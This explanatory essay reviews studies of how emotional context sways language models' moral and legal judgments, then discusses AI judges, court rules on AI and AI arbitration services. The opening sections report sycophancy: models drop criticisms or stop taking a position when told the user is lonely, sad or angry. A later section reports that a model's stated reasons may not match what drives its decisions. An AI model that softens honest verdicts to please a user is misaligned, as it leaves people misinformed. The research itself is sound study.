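A user describing a quarrel to a chatbot may mention that they have been feeling low, or the product may have stored that fact from an earlier conversation. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether this information makes a model less likely to find fault with the user.

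Seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Each model first had to comment on "the narrator's actions" in a post. It then received the same post as an ordinary user message, with no instructions. Ignoring tone, GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply implied that the user had done something wrong.

In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about it, pushed the other jurors during deliberations, and was pleased that the man was now serving 18 years. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called the juror's conduct "highly unethical" and "a severe breach of their duty as a juror". When the user was the juror, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it was also given a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, it replied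 that some satisfaction was understandable.

Even without any mention of mood, the models dropped between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their criticisms when they replied to the user. Li and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, but they also removed the request for an evaluation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing the instructions alone greatly reduces blame, so we can't tell from this part of the experiment how much of the drop came from sycophancy.

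The comparison between moods is better controlled, because the only change is a line in the system prompt about how the user has been feeling. Li and colleagues tested seven feelings. On average, loneliness raised the share of criticisms that models dropped by a further 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points, and Claude and Llama were among the least affected.

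Telling the models that the user was happy produced more than half the effect of saying the user was lonely. This counts against the idea that models are protecting vulnerable users, because a happy user needs no protection. Perhaps any personal detail makes a conversation more like a chat with a friend and less like a request for judgment. Li and colleagues did not test this with a neutral detail, such as "The user has been gardening lately". If the effect of joy is roughly what a neutral detail would produce, only about five points of the 12.9-point loneliness effect are specific to loneliness.

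Claude hardly responded to distress mentioned in the system prompt, but when users said they had been feeling distressed, it dropped about 30 more of its 188 criticisms (16 percentage points). A test that mentions the mood only in the system prompt could therefore miss much of the leniency that Claude's users receive.

A reply that dropped its criticism did not necessarily clear the user, because GPT-4.1 also counted replies that offered comfort and no judgment as finding no fault. A second test, on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, distinguished between agreeing and taking no position. When users were in a negative mood, models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing and more often stopped taking a position. GPT-4o disagreed with about 38 of the opinions when it evaluated them independently. It avoided the question in 24 more of those cases when told that the user had been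 angry than when no mood was mentioned.

Whether this is an error depends on what the user needs. Recent sadness is irrelevant to whether the juror should have disclosed the connection. It could affect blame if it had clouded the juror's judgment during the trial, but the note describes the user's mood around the time of asking. The sadness does matter for how to deliver bad news, and a considerate friend might wait for a better moment. But people post on this forum to find out whether they were wrong, and a reply that omits the answer could leave a lonely user more mistaken than a cheerful one. Isley and colleagues' method of judging first and softening the wording afterwards might avoid this.

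### A story with no connection to the case

Psychologists have long suspected that trivial details of people's surroundings affect their moral behaviour. In experiments, shoppers seemed more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls, and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute how reliable such results are. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, putting an unrelated story before each moral question.

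The researchers took 30 short texts from a database in which people had rated how pleasant each one was, and rewrote them to address the reader as "you". In a pleasant one, you make a sandwich on a Saturday morning and settle down with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting for a friend outside a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their ordinary duties. They also put the word "Later" between the story and the question.

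In the most relevant test for blame, the models had to label 500 brief descriptions of everyday conduct as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability of "wrong".

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
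| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one made the models 24 to 53 points more likely to answer "wrong". All ten unpleasant stories shifted answers in this direction, so one odd text can't explain the result. The differences between pleasant and neutral stories were not statistically reliable, so the evidence that a pleasant story makes these models kinder is weak.

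Unrelated mood is the clearest case of error because none of the usual defences of a changed verdict applies. The man at the station has no bearing on what happened in another case, what the people in it knew or controlled, or what a punishment would achieve. McKenzie and colleagues defend framing on the grounds that a speaker's choice of words can reveal something about the subject, but nobody chose the station story to describe the case. The Supreme Court justices disagreed about sympathy rooted in the evidence, and this feeling has no basis in the evidence. The answer is yes only to the last of the four questions, so the verdict should stay the same.

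People rarely put a story into a prompt for no reason, so a model could reasonably mention the story or ask why it was there. That doesn't excuse condemning almost everything, as Gemma did. But Gemma's 99.7% is so extreme that the model may have been partly judging the wrong text. The man who grabs a stranger's sleeve is behaving badly, and a small model could confuse his conduct with the conduct it was supposed to evaluate. GPT-4.1 is less likely to make that mistake, so its 25-point difference between unpleasant and neutral stories is more worrying.

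The results were less consistent when Shaw and colleagues repeated the test on longer cases, using 250 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability that Qwen3 4B would blame the narrator alone from 63% to 37%. For GPT-4.1, the probability rose from 8% to 12%, which could be chance, and Llama's barely changed. Perhaps a detailed quarrel gives a model more information to judge by than a single line does. But Qwen's change was large, and it was towards leniency, which shows that an unpleasant mood doesn't always increase blame.

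The neutral stories also help separate the effect of mood from the effect of adding any story. In dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B chose the right action 96% of the time with no story, 75% after a neutral story and 66% after an unpleasant one. About 21 of the 30 points lost after unpleasant stories therefore came from adding any story at all, and only the remaining 9 could reflect mood. GPT-4.1 fell only from 100% to 98.6%. Larger models weren't always so steady, since a larger version of Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 99% to 88% after unpleasant stories and hardly at all after neutral ones.

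These dilemmas asked "Which of the following would you do?" right after a story about what had happened to "you". A model could take that as a request to predict how a person in a bad mood would behave, and such a prediction might be accurate. Qwen sometimes did this in its written reasoning. In one case, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" because of an untidy roommate. A question about whether someone else's conduct is wrong is much less likely to be read as a request for such a prediction.

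The same study provides a rough control that Sauter and Schirmer lacked, because both teams drew on the same collection of hard dilemmas. In most of these dilemmas, the first option follows the moral rule. Adding a neutral story changed the average probability of the first option by between −2 and +6 points, and raised it in three of the four models. Extra text alone therefore doesn't seem to push models towards breaking rules, so the shifts after screams and family ties probably came from the content of those additions.

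Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context slightly reduced the effect of unpleasant stories on GPT-4.1 but increased it on Gemma and Llama. Having Qwen3 4B reason before answering made almost no difference to the effect. Unpleasant pictures, such as a photograph of garbage, had weaker effects than unpleasant stories, at most about three points in the obvious dilemmas.

Most prompts don't begin with a description of a smelly stranger, but a model that works through many cases in one conversation might read about a gruesome assault just before Dana's theft. Shaw and colleagues did not test this, and their models were small apart from GPT-4.1, which is now old. It would be easy to test on current models by shuffling the order of the cases.

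### Anger by instruction and anger by activation

The classic experiment on unrelated anger in people is *Sober Second Thought* (1998), by Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock. People who had watched a video meant to make them angry then judged unrelated negligence cases more punitively. The anger had less influence on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Schweitzer and colleagues' angry victim statements also made a harsh sentence more likely, but those statements were about the crime being judged.

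In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in language models. A model can't watch a video and get angry the way a person does, so they induced the emotion by two other methods.

The first is a prompt instructing the model to pretend to be an angry human, with examples of what an angry person might say, such as that everything is annoying. The researchers adjust the strength of the anger with words such as "highly."

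The second method leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as it passes through the model's layers. Tak and colleagues compared the activations for angry and neutral writing and found a direction in those numbers that distinguishes the two. While the model was working on a question, they added a multiple of that direction at certain layers:

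h′ = h + β · v/‖v‖

Here h is the original list of numbers for one piece of text at one layer, v is the anger direction, ‖v‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the push. The model then continues from h′ as usual, though the text contains no instruction to be angry.

Prompting a model to act afraid and changing its activations led to different kinds of reasoning. In one moral question, option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. B saves more lives whatever happens. When prompted to act afraid, Qwen3-4B worked out that B would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose A because its instructions "say to pretend to be in fear". Changing the activations produced reasoning that sounded frightened. A larger Qwen3 model, choosing between two sums of money, wrote "I'm shaking" and then tried to return to the question.

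The prompted model was therefore following instructions, much as JuryBench's models were when they played jurors with assigned backgrounds. Its choice shows what it predicts a frightened person would do, and is poor evidence that fear distorts its own judgment. The activation method avoids this problem because it doesn't instruct the model to act afraid. It also rules out the explanation that the model was looking for a connection between two texts.

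Tak and colleagues then asked the models to rate blame and punishment in legal cases involving accidents and crimes. Qwen3-4B gave more severe punishments when anger was induced, the same direction as Lerner's result in people. The facts of the cases had not changed, so the extra severity was an error.

But other tests make it doubtful that the "anger" in the model works like human anger. In one, a professor accuses a student of adding a section to an exam after it was marked. The evidence is balanced, but the story mentions that the student is on academic probation for missing deadlines. Earlier research found that angry people rely more on such stereotypes when judging guilt. Anger had no reliable effect of this kind on Qwen3-4B with either method, and the other models showed little sign of one. Angry people also give less to welfare claimants. Qwen3-4B gave more when the researchers changed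 its activations and about the same when they used a prompt, so induced anger didn't make it harsher in general.

Disgust raised Qwen3-4B's condemnation ratings under both methods, for harmful and harmless acts alike, though harmful acts still received higher ratings. Researchers still dispute how much disgust unrelated to the act being judged makes people's judgments harsher, so disgust is a weaker point of comparison than anger.

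Results also differed between models, most clearly in tests that involved gambling. Fear induced by a prompt stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling at all, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the safe option, while fear added to its activations only made it more cautious. Prompts generally had larger effects, while changes to activations had smaller, less reliable effects that looked more human. But for Olmo 3, another open model, the prompt gave clearer results in one of the gambling analyses. A finding about Qwen3-4B and punishment may therefore not hold for other models, especially much larger ones, since Tak and colleagues mostly tested models with four to eight billion parameters.

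In Lerner's experiment, people resisted their anger better when they expected to explain themselves. Having a model write out its reasoning may not correct for emotion in the same way. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more responsive to induced emotions, partly because a model can use the extra steps to justify a judgment that fits the emotion. Reasoning also made little difference to how GPT-5.1 responded to emotional additions in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas. This may be because expecting to answer to someone else is different from thinking for longer.

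Changing activations by hand shows how a model behaves in an artificial state, but not whether ordinary text ever produces that state. There is some evidence that it can. Shaw and colleagues cite Nicholas Sofroniew and others (2026), who found patterns inside a language model that become active in situations associated with particular emotions. Patterns related to desperation may push the model towards unethical actions. If an upsetting story activates such a pattern, that could explain why models judged unrelated conduct more harshly afterwards, though neither study tested that link.

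The same technique can also weaken a response to emotion. Sauter and Schirmer found the direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separated the emotional versions of their dilemmas from the plain ones. On 32 dilemmas kept for testing, subtracting this direction cancelled the effect of the emotional wording, and adding it made the effect larger. The intervention lowered scores on general tests of ability by one to three percentage points. They suggest that developers of legal AI systems might want to reduce this sensitivity. However, the direction comes from added text that mixes feeling with facts about suffering, so a model adjusted in this way could ignore a prosecutor's adjectives but also give too little weight to what a victim or a defendant had been through.

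## Whether an artificial judge should be moved by sympathy

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that developers could make legal AI systems less sensitive to emotion, which assumes that a good judge would be less sensitive to it. Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment doesn't settle whether that is true. GPT-4o followed precedent, while American judges seemed to follow their feelings about the defendant. A Washington Post article excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result could show the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

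Separating facts from feelings resolves some of the disagreement. If a sad story contains facts about what happened, why someone acted or what sentence they deserve, any judge should use those facts in the decisions they bear on, as the four questions set out. The harder question is whether a machine should ever be more lenient than the rule and the facts warrant.

### Arguments for indifference

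Almost everyone accepts that two people whose cases are alike in every relevant respect should get the same result. The judge's pity for them is not a relevant respect, so if it changes one of the rulings, the judge has treated somebody unfairly.

The hard part of treating like cases alike is deciding which cases are alike. The Supreme Court held that Monty Lee Eddings's violent childhood was a difference the sentencer had to consider, though a judge who ignored it could claim to be treating him like every other murderer. Compassion may prompt a judge to look for such differences.

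A model can judge consistently and still be wrong. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the parties' home state, even when Wyoming's rule required the other state's. If Wyoming's courts used that model, it would treat everyone in such cases equally but get every ruling wrong. Human judges make different mistakes, whereas a single model would repeat the same one across the state. But such a regular mistake is easy to find, and eight versions of one lawsuit were enough to reveal GPT-4.1's. Consistency is therefore valuable if somebody checks the model against cases with known answers, but dangerous otherwise.

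Another argument is that a judge who responds to stories rewards good storytelling, an objection that also applies to Martha Nussbaum's view of mercy. Many people have no lawyer to tell their story. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the US Ninth Circuit last year, many of them by hand.

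Having chatbots write everyone a good plea may not solve this problem. If anyone can produce a fluent, remorseful statement in a few seconds, a judge can learn very little from its fluency and remorse about the person who submitted it.

A machine judge also lets parties rehearse their cases. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a "Resolution Simulator" that models how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. In principle, a party could try five versions of its story and file the one that did best. This would help the party much more if the system responded to tone than if it responded only to facts.

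Someone who wants judges to respond to people's stories can answer that if a defendant tells a story badly, the court should ask questions. It could ask every defendant the same questions about childhood, health and money, whoever wrote the plea, and a machine could do this cheaply. This seems right, but it concedes most of the argument, because the judgment would then depend on the facts and not on how they are told.

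The remaining argument is about honesty, and it is an objection only to hidden sympathy. A court owes the losing party the reasons that actually decided the case, because an appeal against any other reasons attacks the wrong thing. Judges seldom admit to sympathy, and none of the judges in the war-crimes appeal mentioned it. But a judge can be open about it. "I have reduced the sentence because of her years in care" is a reason that a higher court can review.

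It isn't clear that a machine's reasons would be any more honest. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the reasons a language model gives may not be what motivates its decisions. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations between things like syntax patterns in legal texts, so its decisions would lack the kind of rationale that a valid ruling needs.

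If that argument works, it rules out every AI judge, stern or merciful. But it seems to put too much weight on the mechanism behind a decision. An outsider can test whether a stated reason matters by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes. GPT-5 passed that test in the car case, because its rulings changed with the governing law and stayed the same when the parties' characters changed. A critic could fairly reply that a judge's decisions can track a reason without the judge acting on it. Still, a losing party learns more about what would have changed the result from GPT-5's reasons than from those of a judge who conceals sympathy.

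### Arguments for responding

Rule-makers cannot foresee every case, so some of their rules will produce results they would not have wanted. Sympathy can alert a judge to such results. In the car case, GPT-5 applied the Kansas cap on Beatrice Parker's damages every time the law pointed to Kansas. The human judges, who took part in 2017 and 2018, tended to avoid it. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down because it violated the right to a jury trial. According to Posner and Saran, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, so the judges' discomfort was not unusual.

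But generosity to Parker would make Gary Rodgers pay roughly half of the full award out of his own pocket. The Kansas court also removed the cap openly, for a constitutional reason that applied to later plaintiffs too. A trial judge who misreads Wyoming's plain rule to get around the cap helps only Parker. A model could instead apply the rule and warn a human that the result looks unjust. GPT-5's instructions didn't ask for such a warning, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it would have noticed the problem.

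Posner and Saran also take up a broader argument from the legal realists, who hold that judges depart from formal rules for moral and political reasons, and often should. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law improves partly because judges depart from rules that give bad results.
2. People accept the courts' authority partly because rulings stay fairly close to their sense of justice.
3. A perfectly formalist judge never departs from a rule.
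4. So replacing human judges with formalist machines would slow the law's development and weaken public support for it.

Posner and Saran raise the possibility that a model's perfect record is a danger to the rule of law, but their experiments can't settle the question.

The first premise has some historical support. When murder carried an automatic death sentence in the United States, some jurors refused to convict, and their refusals helped persuade legislatures to give juries a choice of sentence. The jurors didn't have to explain themselves, because legislators could see the pattern in the verdicts.

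Judges' departures from the law are often harder to learn from, because later courts can't easily build on a ruling that leaves out its real reason. In the car case, the share of judges who applied the cap fell short of what the law required by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's firm rule and by 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. With only 61 judges, the difference could be due to chance. But if it is real, the looser standard may have given judges what Posner and Saran call "cover" for doing justice. They suggest that an AI judge might also depart from the law only where the law is vague enough to hide it.

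The bigger difficulty is that the realist argument depends on having many judges. When one judge tries something new, other judges can reject it, and a court of appeal can uphold or overturn it. A single model would make the same departure in every courtroom at once, which is closer to its developer rewriting the law than to a judge developing it. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that machines could reproduce the variety of human judges' experience and moral commitments, or that voters would accept a judge they can't influence through appointments. In his lecture, Posner said that in a close case he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". The realist argument therefore seems a better reason to keep human judges than to build a sympathetic machine.

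Sentencing is different because the law allows leniency. A judge who never shows any fails to use a power that comes with the job, and so would a machine.

One reply is that mercy can be written into the rules. The English guidance on deprived backgrounds tells courts to consider time in care or early neglect, and a machine could do that without feeling anything. It might be fairer than a person if it gave the same credit to a mumbled account as to a polished one. Jeffrie Murphy holds that a reduction the offender deserves is simply justice, so it doesn't require a merciful judge.

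Lists of mitigating factors leave some out. Ohio's, for example, did not include Sandra Lockett's minor role in the robbery. Any workable rule therefore needs an open-ended category, and models differ in the kind of judgment needed to apply one. In JuryBench, the defendants' pleas made some models more lenient on average and others harsher.

A governor or judge who is lenient towards someone who deserves the full penalty gives something up on the public's behalf and can be made to answer for it, whereas a model can't. The American Arbitration Association makes a related point about its own system in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, writing that AI lacks the "lived legal judgment" and accountability of a human. So it seems sensible to leave this kind of mercy to people, for example by letting a machine calculate the ordinary sentence and a judge reduce it.

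Even that arrangement could keep judges from showing mercy. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's conclusions even when they may be wrong. A judge who sees a calculated sentence of 12 months before hearing about the offender may never seriously consider six. The judge would probably do better to form a view before looking at the machine's figure.

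### Whose recommendation mock jurors follow

Psychological experiments can partly test the realist argument's claim about public acceptance. People might reject a machine's judgment most strongly in cases that seem to call for compassion. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested this in two online experiments in Japan, where lay and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together.

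The first experiment included 1,735 people and the second 1,731. Each participant read about a killing and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). In the first experiment, a woman strangled her sleeping husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to move out.

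Participants also learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had reached opposite conclusions. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the reverse. If participants trusted the judge more than the AI, they should have given harsher sentences when the judge recommended prison. Watamura and colleagues expected this in the cases with mitigating circumstances.

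| Case | Average with mitigating circumstances | Average without | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife kills husband | 3.43 | 5.20 | 0.8 |
| Son kills mother | 3.64 | 5.98 | 1.15 |

Mitigating circumstances had a large effect in both experiments. It made no detectable difference which adviser recommended prison, with or without those circumstances. The results are consistent with an overall difference between advisers of up to about half a point, much less than the 1.8 and 2.3 points between the two versions of each case.

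Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but equal indifference would produce the same result. The two advisers always disagreed, and no group decided without advice, so participants may have ignored both advisers and judged the story for themselves. The instructions also said that the AI had received the same information about mitigating circumstances as the judge, which may have eased the worry the experiments were designed to test.

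The main analysis excluded about half of the participants in each experiment because they got at least one of three factual questions about the case wrong. The remaining samples of 787 and 860 were large enough to detect fairly small effects, but these participants were probably more careful readers than average.

Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found more resistance to machines. Chen and colleagues found that participants rated a human judge's decision as procedurally fairer than a robot's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted a human judge more than an algorithm in a divorce case, and trusted the algorithm even less when the partner had mental health problems. But Watamura and other colleagues found that people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot expressed empathy for the defendant.

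These results concern trust, and a machine can express empathy without letting it affect the sentence it imposes. Isley and colleagues' method, which decides first and softens the wording afterwards, could produce such a judge. That judge might be popular, but a defendant could reasonably feel misled if the kind words had no connection with the decision.

Watamura's participants seem to have wanted the circumstances to count. A wife who kills to escape violence has a different motive from one who is tired of her husband's illness, so participants were mostly responding to relevant facts. The illness may also have made the second killing seem worse, in which case the difference between the two cases doesn't measure mitigation alone. The experiments suggest that a judge who ignored such facts would judge differently from the public. They can't show whether the public would let a machine weigh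 those facts on its own, because participants always made the final decision themselves.

### Courts' rules on AI

Surveys mentioned in Posner's lecture suggest that most US federal judges already use AI in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case.

Official rules generally leave the decision to a person. In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI will "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. US federal guidance from July 2025 advises judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check anything it produces, InternetUA reports. The guidance is not public, but the judiciary described it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley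 after two judges admitted that AI had been used to prepare court documents containing errors.

Quebec's rules are more detailed. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that the province's courts adopted them after a newspaper reported that a judge's AI-assisted decision cited cases that did not exist. Judges may use AI to revise or translate text they have written, but not to analyse facts, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. A judge who followed these rules would have little chance to pass on a model's response to a sad story, although using AI to rephrase a paragraph could still change its tone.

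### Arbitration services that draft awards

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator, which Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived, at Least in Some Cases* describes as the first tool a major arbitration body has used to generate awards. Developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The Association has since opened it to some commercial disputes, according to its *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. Both parties must agree to use it.

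The parties submit their arguments and evidence in writing. The system summarises them, and each side can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the system's analysis or draft.

Some of these steps could affect how much storytelling matters. A summary may remove emotional wording before the system analyses the case, but it may also omit a relevant detail, which the parties can correct only if they notice. Both parties present their side, unlike in the forum posts about everyday quarrels. Construction companies also have less personal hardship to describe than criminal defendants do. This difference will matter less if the Association expands into consumer and employment disputes, as it expects to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute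 Resolution* (2026).

Legislators and courts have started to limit arbitrators' use of AI. An early version of a California bill, SB 574, said arbitrators "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that this would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in California. The bill still banned delegating decisions as it neared enactment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. A Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

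### No published outcomes

No court or arbitration service appears to have published the results of AI-assisted decisions broken down by type of party or by how the parties told their stories. The evidence on sympathy and artificial judges therefore comes from experiments.

The American Arbitration Association publishes figures on its system's speed and cost, but not on who wins. It reports that the system resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. These figures must have begun as estimates, because the system had not yet produced its first award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that quotes similar savings.

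Outsiders will find it hard to fill the gap. Arbitration is confidential, so nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI on their own initiative. In a case that reached a federal court in California, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the games company Valve. The court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use would have invalidated the award. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts also generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

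Win rates alone wouldn't settle the question, because parties with better stories may also have better cases. A service that keeps its drafts could learn more by rerunning old cases through the system with the same facts in plainer words. It could also publish anonymous totals of how often human arbitrators change the drafts, and in whose favour.
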